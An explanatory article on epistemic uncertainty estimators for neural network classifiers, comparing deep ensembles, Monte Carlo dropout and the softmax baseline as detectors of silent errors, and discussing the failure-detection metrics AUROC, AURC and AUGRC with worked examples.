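# Epistemic Uncertainty Estimators for Neural Networks Compared as Failure Detectors

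## Silent errors and the two kinds of uncertainty

Uncertainty estimation gives each of a neural network's predictions a score that indicates how far a user can trust it. Much of the work concerns classifiers, which sort inputs such as photographs into a fixed set of classes. A classifier outputs wrong labels in the same form as right ones, so a main use of the score is to help users catch mistakes they couldn't detect from the label alone.

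In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) trained a network to classify close-up photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. They held back the images from one hospital, the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, to stand in for a new clinic where the network might be used. Some malignant lesions in those images were smaller, brighter and rounder than the malignant ones in the training set, which made them look like benign lesions. The network labelled several of them benign, and an add-on trained to predict whether the classifier is right gave these predictions high confidence scores. Bungert and colleagues call this a silent failure because the prediction is wrong and nothing in the system flags it. A clinic that relied on such a system would not check the lesion again.

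Such errors also occur on ordinary photographs. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) reproduces two images that a strong network of the time misclassified. Both are test images from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled pictures. The network assigned a probability of 83 percent to "typewriter keyboard" for one image and 88 percent to "stone wall" for the other.

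More recently, *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu, 2026) measured the effect by training networks on some subtypes of 25 broad categories, such as dog and fungus, and testing them on the subtypes left out. For a standard image network, ResNet-50, accuracy fell from 91.0 to 60.7 percent, while average confidence fell only from 93.4 to 82.3 percent. When Su and colleagues instead degraded images of the familiar subtypes until accuracy had dropped by the same amount, confidence dropped by 18.6 points rather than 10.8. The confidence score therefore responds a good deal less to a clean picture of something new, which is roughly what the skin-lesion network faced, than to a visibly degraded picture of something familiar.

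### What a failure detector does

One remedy is to build a more accurate classifier, but every classifier will make some mistakes, and failure detection deals with those that remain. A failure detector decides whether to accept the classifier's answer, without changing it. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) describes the usual set-up, in which each prediction gets a confidence score and the operator picks a threshold. The system accepts predictions that score at or above the threshold and abstains on the rest. What happens after an abstention depends on the application. In medicine the obvious step is to send the case to a human, and *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) gives this as its reason for using failure detection.

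*UQMIA* (2026), a tutorial on uncertainty in medical imaging, distinguishes two ways a clinical model can fail, confident error and indiscriminate caution, and treats confident error as more dangerous because it is invisible. Indiscriminate caution is also a failure because a detector that sends every case to a human catches every error but saves no work. A useful score must rank wrong predictions below correct ones in confidence, so that a threshold can remove them while discarding few correct ones. No threshold will help much if the errors are scattered among the correct predictions.

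Several research fields have worked on such scores with little contact between them. Some researchers quantify a model's predictive uncertainty, some train a separate component to predict errors, and others test whether an input resembles the training data. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out that these fields all state the same eventual goal, detecting a classifier's failures in real use, but each evaluates progress differently.

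### Softmax probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities. For logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$ over $C$ classes it gives class $c$ the probability

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_C}}.$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The largest of these, 0.67, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the simplest confidence score. It requires no extra computation because the network already produces it, so a more elaborate estimator is worth its added computation only if it improves on MSP.

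The formula can contribute to silent failures because it divides a total of 1 among the classes in the training set, leaving no share for "none of these" or "nothing like this in training". Suppose a skin-lesion classifier outputs 0.5 for malignant. Lesions that look like this may really be malignant half the time, or the training set may have held almost no lesions of that kind, making the 0.5 little more than an accident of training. The classifier outputs the same pair of numbers in both cases.

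### Aleatoric, epistemic and total uncertainty

These two readings of the 0.5 correspond to the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, which machine learning adopted from risk analysis and reliability engineering, according to *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026). Aleatoric uncertainty is due to randomness or ambiguity in the data, and epistemic uncertainty is due to the model's lack of knowledge. More training data could in principle remove epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. Total uncertainty combines the two.

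Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with a coin and a word. Before a coin toss, even someone with a perfect model of the coin can offer only probabilities for heads and tails. A person who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but a dictionary settles the matter. They also borrow an example from weather forecasting to separate uncertainty about whether it will rain from uncertainty about the probability of rain. A forecaster can be quite certain that the chance of rain is 50 percent, or can put it at 20 percent while having too little data to trust that figure.

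Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on how the problem is set up. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of two classes that overlap when each example is described by a single measurement. In the overlap, more data of the same sort cannot tell the classes apart, so the uncertainty there is aleatoric. A second measurement may separate them cleanly. Similarly, a photograph of a skin lesion may leave a doubt that a biopsy would resolve. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) therefore describes the split as a modelling convention that depends on the chosen features and class of models, not as an intrinsic property of the data.

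Epistemic uncertainty has more than one source. A limited training set may lead to the wrong choice of model within a family, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman call approximation uncertainty. The family may also contain no good model, which they call model uncertainty. Most methods for neural networks fix the architecture in advance and estimate only the uncertainty about its weights, so they address approximation uncertainty but largely leave out model uncertainty.

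### From one network to many

Ordinary training produces a single setting of the network's weights, the millions of adjustable numbers inside it. Other settings would have fitted the training images about as well but might give different answers on other images. Estimating epistemic uncertainty requires information about those differences.

Bayesian statistics supplies a way to describe them. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over weights $w$ before any data come in, and multiplies the prior by how well each setting explains the training data $D$. After rescaling, the result is the posterior $p(w \mid D)$, the distribution over weights once the data have had their say. To predict the class $y$ of an input $x$, one averages the predictions of all possible weight settings, each counted in proportion to its posterior probability:

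$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw.$$

This is model averaging. Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a neural network, so in practice one averages the softmax outputs of a modest number $M$ of networks. As the training set grows without limit, the posterior narrows to a point and the epistemic uncertainty disappears.

For a given input, each weight setting yields one vector of class probabilities, so a distribution over weights yields a distribution over probability vectors, called the second-order distribution. With two classes, a single number determines the whole vector, such as the probability $\theta$ that the lesion is malignant. The second-order distribution then shows how plausible each value of $\theta$ is. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) compare several shapes of this two-class distribution in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine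 Learning*. All the probability may sit close to $\theta = 0.5$, as for a fair coin that someone has tossed thousands of times. Or half may sit at 0 and half at 1, which means that one outcome is certain but we don't know which. Both distributions average to 0.5, so the averaged prediction loses the information about their spread.

### Splitting the entropy

To use the spread as a score one has to boil it down to a number. The usual route goes through entropy, a measure of how evenly a probability vector spreads over the classes:

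$$H(p) = -\sum_{c} p_c \log_2 p_c.$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. For two classes, it ranges from 0 bits, when one class has probability 1, to 1 bit, when both have probability 0.5.

Take $M$ networks, or members, with outputs $p_1, \dots, p_M$ for one input, and let $\bar p$ be their average. The entropy of the average, $H(\bar p)$, is the predictive entropy. It stands for total uncertainty, and *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) describes it as the most widely accepted measure of predictive uncertainty. The average of the members' own entropies is the expected entropy, which stands for the aleatoric part: it is the doubt that would remain, on average, if one knew which member to believe. The difference between them is the mutual information between the label and the weights, and it stands for the epistemic part:

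$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\text{mutual information}}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

An example with two members and two classes shows how the decomposition works. If both members output (0.5, 0.5), their average is also (0.5, 0.5), so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each member's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the expected entropy equals the total and all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one member instead outputs (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), the average and the total are unchanged, but each member's own entropy is 0, so all of the uncertainty is epistemic. Real outputs mostly fall between these two cases.

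| Member A | Member B | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Predictive entropy is identical in the top three rows because it depends only on the average prediction, but mutual information differs between them. In the bottom row, every measure is zero, and would still be zero if the other class were the true one.

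Mutual information can also be interpreted in terms of error. The log loss of a forecast is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the true class. If one member in the row with (1, 0) and (0, 1) is right, its loss is 0 and the loss of the averaged forecast is 1 bit. The extra bit is the regret, the part of the expected loss that a perfect predictor would have avoided. Paplhám and colleagues note that for a Bayesian model, mutual information exactly equals the log-loss regret expected under the model's own posterior. A poor posterior will therefore give a poor estimate of the regret.

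For a single network, the formulas always give an epistemic part of zero, because the average prediction is just that network's own prediction. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) notes this about its own single-network baseline. The zero therefore doesn't show that the network has learned enough.

The decomposition is algebraically sound, but its two parts may not track different things in a real network. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, found them highly correlated in practice.

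### The estimators

The methods differ mainly in where the second-order distribution comes from, and in whether they produce one at all.

A deep ensemble is a group of networks, commonly five, that start from different random weights and train separately on the same task. Their outputs are the members in the formulas above. An ensemble of five takes five times as much computation as a single network, both to train and to make each prediction.

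Monte Carlo dropout gets its ensemble members from one network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on after training and runs the same input through many times, so each pass uses a slightly different version of the network.

The Laplace approximation takes a trained network and places a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution over its weights, centred on their trained values. The curvature of the loss sets the distribution's width, so the distribution is narrow where a small change in a weight makes the fit much worse. Practitioners often apply the approximation to the last layer only, which keeps the computation manageable.

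Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples a network's weights by simulating physical trajectories through weight space. Given enough time, the samples follow the exact posterior for the chosen network and prior. The method requires so much computation that it has mainly been used with neural networks as a reference for judging faster approximations.

Evidential networks output the second-order distribution in a single pass, without sampling. Their outputs are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over probability vectors. These parameters are roughly counts of evidence for each class. Counts of (1, 1) and (50, 50) both give a mean prediction of (0.5, 0.5), but the larger counts give a much narrower distribution and so lower epistemic uncertainty.

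Distance-based methods measure how far an input lies from the training data, usually in the network's internal feature space rather than in raw pixels. They treat a large distance as high epistemic uncertainty. Many of these methods output only this distance and no second-order distribution, so the entropy split does not apply to them.

Gillis and Trappenberg insist on separating the method that generates a set of predictions from the measure that summarises them. Monte Carlo dropout, for example, can be used to score an input by the highest averaged probability, predictive entropy, mutual information or another measure. Mucsányi and colleagues tried fourteen such summaries on the methods that produce a distribution. A result for "dropout" or "ensembles" is therefore always a result for a particular pairing of method and summary, and a good result may not be due to the epistemic component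 of the uncertainty at all.

### The hope behind epistemic scores

The argument for using epistemic uncertainty to find errors is roughly that training data constrain a network's answers tightly near the training examples and loosely elsewhere. Where the constraint is loose, networks that fit the data equally well should disagree, and a network is also more likely to be wrong. High epistemic uncertainty should therefore mark likely errors, including those that a single softmax output does not reveal. On the new hospital's skin lesions, some members would ideally output "malignant" while others output "benign".

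Ensemble members can disagree on an input that their average classifies correctly. They can also agree on one that it misclassifies, either because they share the mistake or because the input is ambiguous and each member outputs something near (0.5, 0.5). If the two classes are equally likely, a prediction on such an ambiguous input will be wrong about half the time, even though its mutual information is close to zero.

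Still, there is evidence that such a flag can help. *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (2026) applied Monte Carlo dropout to a classifier trained on 137,593 chest X-rays to detect eight findings. The epistemic score identified confident predictions that were prone to error. An AI agent that supports clinical decisions then received this information as either raw scores or a yes-or-no warning. The raw scores did not help, but with the warning, confident misdiagnoses on unreliable findings fell from 8.5 to 2.7 percent.

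This large reduction shows that an agent can act on a well-presented flag. To credit the reduction to epistemic uncertainty in particular, we would want to see how well the same warning works when it is triggered by the same classifier's maximum softmax probability. Computing that probability takes one pass through the network, while dropout takes many.

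## Measuring how well a score finds errors

To find out whether a softmax warning would have helped the chest X-ray agent as much as the dropout warning did, we need to measure how well each score separates wrong predictions from right ones. Researchers use several measures, and the choice can determine which detector ranks higher. A small example with two models and ten predictions each shows this.

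### Ranking errors above correct predictions

The most common of these numbers is failure AUROC. The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", but there is an easier way to read it. Pick one of the model's errors and one of its correct predictions at random. Failure AUROC is the probability that the error has the higher uncertainty score. With $n_e$ errors, $n_c$ correct predictions and uncertainty scores $u$, it is

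$$\text{AUROC}_f = \frac{1}{n_e\, n_c} \sum_{i \text{ wrong}} \; \sum_{j \text{ right}} \mathbb{1}[u_i > u_j],$$

where a tie counts as half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random one gives 0.5 on average.

Model A makes two errors in ten predictions, at its second and fifth lowest confidence scores. Seven of the eight correct predictions have higher confidence than the first error, and five have higher confidence than the second. Of the 16 pairs of an error and a correct prediction, 12 are therefore in the right order, so failure AUROC is 0.75. Model B makes four errors in ten predictions, at its four lowest confidence scores. All 24 pairs are in the right order, so its failure AUROC is 1.0.

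An operator who has to catch nearly every error may prefer the false-positive rate at a fixed detection rate. This is the share of correct predictions that the detector flags when its threshold is set to flag a chosen share of the errors, often 95 percent. To catch both of A's errors, the detector must flag the five least confident predictions. These include three of the eight correct predictions, so the rate is 3 in 8. For B it is zero. Published false-positive rates can mean different things, because papers differ in which predictions they treat as positive. Jaeger and colleagues treat correct predictions as positive, so their false-positive rate is the share of errors that the system accepts.

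B has the better detector by both measures, but neither measure reflects that B is wrong twice as often as A.

### Risk and coverage

In selective prediction, coverage is the share of predictions that the system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among those accepted. A stricter threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers risk. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage over all thresholds.

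*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) plots such curves for ImageNet classifiers, with MSP as the score. One model reaches a 2 percent error rate while answering 61.9 percent of inputs, but another reaches it only when coverage is cut to 36.2 percent. The error rate of a third, EfficientNet-V2-XL, stays at 5 percent or more however many inputs it rejects. Its error rate also rises at low coverage, which means that some of its most confident answers are wrong.

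AURC, the area under this curve, condenses it into one number. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, write it as a plain average. Sort the $n$ predictions from most to least confident, and let $L_i$ be the number of errors among the first $i$. Then

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{L_i}{i}.$$

For the two models the sum runs as follows.

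| Predictions accepted | Errors accepted, A | Risk, A | Errors accepted, B | Risk, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.167 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.143 | 1 | 0.143 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.125 | 2 | 0.250 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.222 | 3 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.200 | 4 | 0.400 |
| **AURC** | | **0.086** | | **0.113** |

Lower is better, so the order has flipped and A is now ahead of B. An operator who accepts eight predictions lets through one silent error with A and two with B, even though B's score ranks its errors perfectly.

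The table also shows a limit of the average. An operator who accepts exactly six predictions is better off with B, because none of those six is wrong. Cattelan and Silva point out that when two curves cross like this, the better model depends on the operating point, which AURC doesn't show. Franc and colleagues interpret AURC as the expected risk when someone picks the coverage uniformly at random. A clinic that knows it can send a tenth of its cases to a specialist should look at the risk at 90 percent coverage instead.

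AURC is also hard to compare across problems, because even an ideal score leaves some area under the curve. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) gives this area as about $r + (1-r)\ln(1-r)$ for a classifier with error rate $r$, which is roughly 0.05 when the error rate is 29 percent. A random ordering has an expected AURC equal to the error rate, so an AURC of about 0.05 can come from an ideal score on a classifier with 29 percent errors or a useless score on one with 5 percent errors.

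The 2018 paper therefore subtracts the ideal value, which gives the excess AURC. Cattelan and Silva object that the excess still depends heavily on the classifier's error rate, and they rescale it:

$$\text{normalised AURC} = \frac{\text{AURC} - \text{AURC}_{\text{ideal}}}{r - \text{AURC}_{\text{ideal}}}.$$

Normalised AURC is 0 for an ideal ordering and 1 for a random one. Model A scores about 0.32 and model B scores 0, so B does better again. Normalised and plain AURC can rank the models differently because normalised AURC measures the ordering, while plain AURC measures the classifier and its score together.

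### Chow's rule

Given a fixed classifier, what would the ideal score be? The answer goes back to C. K. Chow, who worked it out in 1970 for a system that pays a price for abstaining. Suppose an error costs 1 and an abstention costs $c$, somewhere between 0 and 1. Let $h(x)$ be the classifier's answer for input $x$, and let

$$r(x) = P(y \neq h(x) \mid x)$$

be the conditional probability that this answer is wrong. Accepting the answer costs $r(x)$ on average and abstaining costs $c$. The cheaper choice is to accept when $r(x) < c$ and abstain when $r(x) > c$. Each input contributes its own cost to the total, so making the cheaper choice on every input gives the lowest total.

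*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case of two classes with $c = 0.2$. The system should answer "positive" when the probability of the positive class is above 0.8, answer "negative" when it is below 0.2, and abstain in between. The decision depends only on where the probability falls relative to these thresholds, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same answer.

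In many applications, nobody can assign a numerical penalty to abstaining. A clinic, for example, may have a fixed amount of specialist time, which fixes the coverage. The same score, $r(x)$, is still the best one. Suppose the system accepts some inputs with a 30 percent chance of error and rejects equally common inputs with a 10 percent chance. Swapping the two groups leaves coverage unchanged and lowers the error rate among accepted inputs. Such swaps remain possible until every accepted input has an $r(x)$ no higher than any rejected one, which amounts to a threshold on $r(x)$. Franc and colleagues prove this for a fixed coverage and also for a fixed limit on risk, with a random choice for inputs exactly on the threshold. The proofs hold for any fixed classifier, including a poor one.

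Ranking by $r(x)$ therefore gives the lowest possible risk at every coverage, and so the lowest possible AURC for the classifier. Any score that orders the inputs the same way does equally well. Franc and colleagues call such a score a proper uncertainty score.

If a network's softmax outputs were the true class probabilities, $r(x)$ would be exactly one minus the MSP, and no estimator could beat the MSP at this task. The rule ranks inputs only by their chance of error, regardless of the cause. An ambiguous lesion and an unfamiliar one therefore rank equally if the classifier has a 40 percent chance of error on each. A task that targets only the regret calls for a different score, as Paplhám and colleagues show.

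The measures above treat all errors as equally harmful. This is a crude assumption for skin lesions, because a missed melanoma does more harm than a needless biopsy. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) argues that metrics should allow other loss functions for such reasons, especially where some classes are rare. Chow's rule still applies, with expected loss replacing the probability of error.

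### Detectors that change the classifier

Failure AUROC is a fair way to compare estimators that add a score without changing the network, because every score is tested on the same errors. Many other estimators change the predictions, for example by averaging several networks (ensembles), altering training (dropout) or using a different training loss. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) concludes that failure AUROCs from different models cannot be compared directly, because each model makes different errors and so has a different detection problem.

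Jaeger and colleagues begin their critique of evaluation practice by arguing that failure AUROC can reward a method for making the classifier worse. They imagine three methods that tell apes from bears and output identical confidence scores. One of them damages the classifier during training, which adds errors on images with low confidence. Those errors are easy to detect, so this method gets the highest failure AUROC of the three.

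The area under the precision-recall curve, another common metric, has the same problem. Precision is the share of flagged predictions that are wrong, and it tends to rise simply because the classifier makes more errors. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) notes that a higher value may mean better detection or a worse classifier. According to Jaeger and colleagues, the metric typically peaks at the start of training, when most of the network's predictions are wrong.

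*Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) warned that failure AUROC implicitly encourages researchers to give up accuracy, and proposed AURC for comparing methods. *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) argued in response that this effect appears mainly in artificial examples. Across 484 models, the rank correlation between failure AUROC and accuracy was 0.03, and the model with the highest AUROC had the fourth highest accuracy.

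That is good evidence that failure AUROC doesn't generally reward bad classifiers. Individual comparisons can still mislead, though, and Jaeger and colleagues report one that did. ConfidNet, an add-on network that learns to predict how much probability the classifier gives to the true class, had a higher failure AUROC than averaged dropout predictions on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. But dropout had also made the classifier more accurate, and it had the better (lower) AURC on both datasets. Multiplied by 1,000, its AURC was 67.0 against ConfidNet's 72.7 on CIFAR-100, and 5.23 against 5.32 on CIFAR-10.

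AURC fixes the comparison by counting every error a method makes, whether or not its score catches some of them. But AURC alone doesn't show where an improvement came from. An ensemble may have a lower AURC than a single network only because it makes fewer mistakes, even if its score is no better at identifying them. To credit the uncertainty score, we also need to check accuracy and a ranking measure. *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection* (2023) argues for the cleaner experiment of running different detectors on the same trained model.

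Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, trace a second weakness of AURC to its formula. An error near the top of the confidence ranking counts toward the risk at almost every coverage, and at low coverage it is a large share of the few predictions included. In a list of ten predictions, an error adds 0.29 to AURC if it is ranked first, 0.19 if second and 0.01 if last. AURC can therefore improve while accuracy and failure AUROC both get worse.

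On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found that dropout with predictive entropy had a better AURC than a method with better accuracy and better ranking. The more accurate method made 446 errors, and four very confident ones accounted for much of its worse AURC. The images behind such errors were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC was partly penalising the classifier for mistakes in the test set.

Their alternative, AUGRC, divides the number of accepted errors by all predictions rather than by the accepted ones. It is the rate of silent failures averaged over thresholds, and it follows directly from accuracy and failure AUROC:

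$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC}_f)\cdot \text{acc}\,(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2.$$

This metric always improves when either quantity improves. Model A gets 0.06 and model B gets 0.08, so A stays ahead with the lower value. Changing the metric can affect rankings more on real data. When Traub and colleagues re-ranked 13 scores on six datasets, the top three changed on five of them, and resampling the test images 500 times indicated that chance did not explain the differences. Much of the literature still reports AURC, and a narrow lead on that metric deserves some suspicion.

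### Ranking and calibration

A score is calibrated if its confidence matches how often the model is right, so that 80 percent of predictions with confidence 0.8 are correct. Failure AUROC and AURC, which measure error detection, depend only on the order of the scores. Squaring every confidence, for example, turns 0.9 into 0.81 and 0.6 into 0.36, which changes the calibration but not the order. Any strictly increasing rescaling also preserves the order, so it can improve or worsen calibration without changing either metric.

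Two scores can be equally good at finding errors but differ in calibration, as Bernhardt and colleagues show in a simulation of 10,000 predictions. Two models give identical labels, and the confidence scores of one are a shifted copy of the other's. Both have a failure AUROC of 0.82, but they differ in expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence. Conversely, a classifier that is right 80 percent of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, but its score is useless for finding errors because it ranks all answers equally.

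Temperature scaling, the most popular way to calibrate a network, divides all the logits by a constant $T$ before the softmax. This preserves the MSP ranking when there are two classes but can change it when there are three or more. For example, an input with probabilities (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) has a higher MSP than one with (0.48, 0.26, 0.26). At $T = 0.5$, which squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, the first input's MSP becomes 0.51 and the second's becomes 0.63.

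Calibrating a network may slightly improve or worsen its detection performance. *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection* reports slight gains on the CIFAR datasets, where the networks were already well calibrated. Cattelan and Silva tested 84 ImageNet classifiers and found that the adjustment that gave the best calibration improved ranking only slightly. Among the adjustments that still output probabilities, the one that improved ranking most did not significantly improve calibration and sometimes harmed it.

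An operator can set a threshold without calibrated scores. Jaeger and colleagues used labelled validation images to choose a threshold for ConfidNet on CIFAR-100 that would limit the error rate among accepted predictions to 15 percent. The error rate stayed within that limit on new images of the same kind, but began to exceed it once they corrupted the images. Calibration also tends to worsen under such shifts. Calibration does matter, however, when a person reads the number itself, as when a doctor weighs a stated 80 percent against other findings.

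Log loss and the Brier score (the squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the outcome) mix the two qualities. Jaeger and colleagues object to them as measures of failure detection for this reason and because they apply only to probabilities, so they can't evaluate a score such as a distance in feature space.

### Errors and unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection uses the same AUROC formula, but the labels mark whether an input is unlike the training data, not whether the classifier got it right. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* points out one technical advantage of these labels, which is that they are the same for every model, so one can compare AUROCs across models.

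However, the OOD test may have little to do with errors. Consider again a classifier of apes and bears. If it labels a familiar kind of bear in a familiar setting as an ape, a perfect OOD detector misses the error because nothing about the input is unusual. If it correctly labels a kind of ape that was missing from the training set, a perfect OOD detector flags the input, while a perfect error detector accepts it. Both detectors flag a photograph of a meerkat, because it is unlike the training data and neither available label is correct.

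Jaeger and colleagues observe that much work on OOD detection never measures the failures it is meant to catch. A detector even scores better on the usual test for keeping familiar inputs that the classifier gets wrong. They also object that work on error detection mostly uses test images from the same source as the training images, where the failures that people worry about in practice are rare. They ask for tests on a wide range of shifts, including corrupted images, new hospitals, unseen subtypes and unseen classes, with the classifier's own errors as the target wherever a classifier exists. The exception is the test on unseen classes, where they leave out errors on familiar inputs so that the result reflects only the new classes.

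### How far results vary between training runs

The starting weights and the order of the training examples depend on a random seed, so two runs of one method make different errors. If a table reports only one run per method, its ranking of the methods may be due to chance.

In *A Tale of Two Variances*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a score can vary between runs of the same experiment. They repeated each experiment 50 times on six regression datasets, where the network predicts a quantity instead of a class, and scored the predicted distributions against the observed values. On a dataset of bicycle rentals in Seoul, with 100 training examples, the score from a single run of an ordinary network with a learned variance typically differed from the 50-run average by 93.6 percent of that average. It had a 5.9 percent chance of falling within 10 percent of the average. Deep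 ensembles were also unstable at some intermediate training sizes, while Monte Carlo dropout was much steadier.

These figures are an extreme case for failure detection. Each repetition used a new training set and a new seed, the networks were small, and the instability shrank considerably when Zhan and colleagues changed the loss that trains the variance output. The spikes did not appear in their classification experiments, which used the Brier score. Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen methods on CIFAR-10 images with repeated human labels and found that the ranking for each task stayed stable across seeds.

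Classification results can also be noisy. Jaeger and colleagues averaged five runs on most of their datasets but needed ten on CAMELYON, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, because the results there varied so much. Accurate classifiers are also harder to evaluate because they leave few errors to rank. The strongest CIFAR-10 network in that study was right on 98.8 percent of 9,000 test images, so its failure AUROC depends on about 110 mistakes. A one-point lead on such a test set could easily disappear with a different random seed.

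## The maximum softmax probability as a baseline

In practice, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is a strong baseline for detecting a network's mistakes, even though networks are often overconfident. Most alternatives improve on it only for some datasets or some kinds of error, and many do worse.

### How an overconfident network can rank its errors

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) established MSP as the standard baseline. They accepted that softmax probabilities are misleading as measures of confidence. The exponentials in the formula turn a small rise in one logit into a large change in probability, and a digit classifier given random noise had an average MSP of 91 percent. They then measured whether these inflated values could still separate wrong predictions from correct ones.

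| Task | Error rate (%) | Mean MSP on errors (%) | Failure AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.7 | 86 | 0.97 |
| Photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 5.0 | 80 | 0.93 |
| Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 20.7 | 66 | 0.87 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 11.9 | 74 | 0.82 |
| Parts of speech in news text | 3.7 | 71 | 0.96 |
| Parts of speech in tweets | 12.6 | 69 | 0.89 |

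The digit classifier's average confidence in its wrong answers was 86 percent. But its correct answers mostly had higher confidence, so a randomly chosen error had lower confidence than a randomly chosen correct answer 97 percent of the time.

A suitable threshold can compensate for even greater overconfidence. In the simulation by Bernhardt and colleagues, the overconfident model has a confidence of $0.9 + 0.1p$ when its true chance of being right is $p$, so its confidence never falls below 0.9. Rejecting this model's predictions below 0.95 removes the same predictions as rejecting those below 0.5 from its calibrated counterpart. Overconfidence harms error detection only when it raises the confidence of some errors above that of correct predictions.

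Confidence can rank failures worse than a random ordering would, even when its calibration error is low. On a large set of chest X-rays, *SpatialUQ* (2026) reports a calibration error of only 0.0015 for temperature-scaled confidence but a failure AUROC of 0.40, compared with 0.50 for a random ordering. The paper counts a prediction as a failure when its Brier score is in the worst quarter, not when the label is wrong, so the 0.40 is not comparable with the other figures in this section.

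### What MSP measures and what it leaves out

Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the largest exponential shows what MSP depends on. If $\hat y$ is the predicted class, then

$$\text{MSP} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{c \neq \hat y} e^{-(z_{\hat y} - z_c)}}.$$

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) depends only on the gaps between the largest logit and the others. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give an MSP of 0.67, and so do logits of 12, 11 and 10. With two classes, the single gap grows with the distance between the input's features and the decision boundary, where the classes tie. Inputs near the boundary are often ambiguous, and a slightly different training set might have put them on the other side. MSP is low for these inputs, so it helps detect many ordinary errors.

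Researchers disagree about whether the maximum softmax probability (MSP) also reflects epistemic uncertainty, the network's lack of knowledge. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects a page of published statements that softmax outputs capture aleatoric uncertainty and miss epistemic uncertainty. Pearce and colleagues (2021) partly disagreed. According to the summary of their work in *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026), the structure of decision boundaries and a filtering effect in deep networks both make MSP correlate with epistemic uncertainty. *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026) explains that filtering occurs because unfamiliar inputs rarely contain the distinguishing features the network has learned to detect, so they tend to produce weaker activations. Weaker activations usually mean smaller gaps between logits,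 and therefore a lower MSP.

This fails when an unfamiliar input does contain those features. According to the same summary of Pearce and colleagues, such overlap causes more of these failures than extrapolation far from the training data does. The malignant lesions at the new hospital that look benign are an example.

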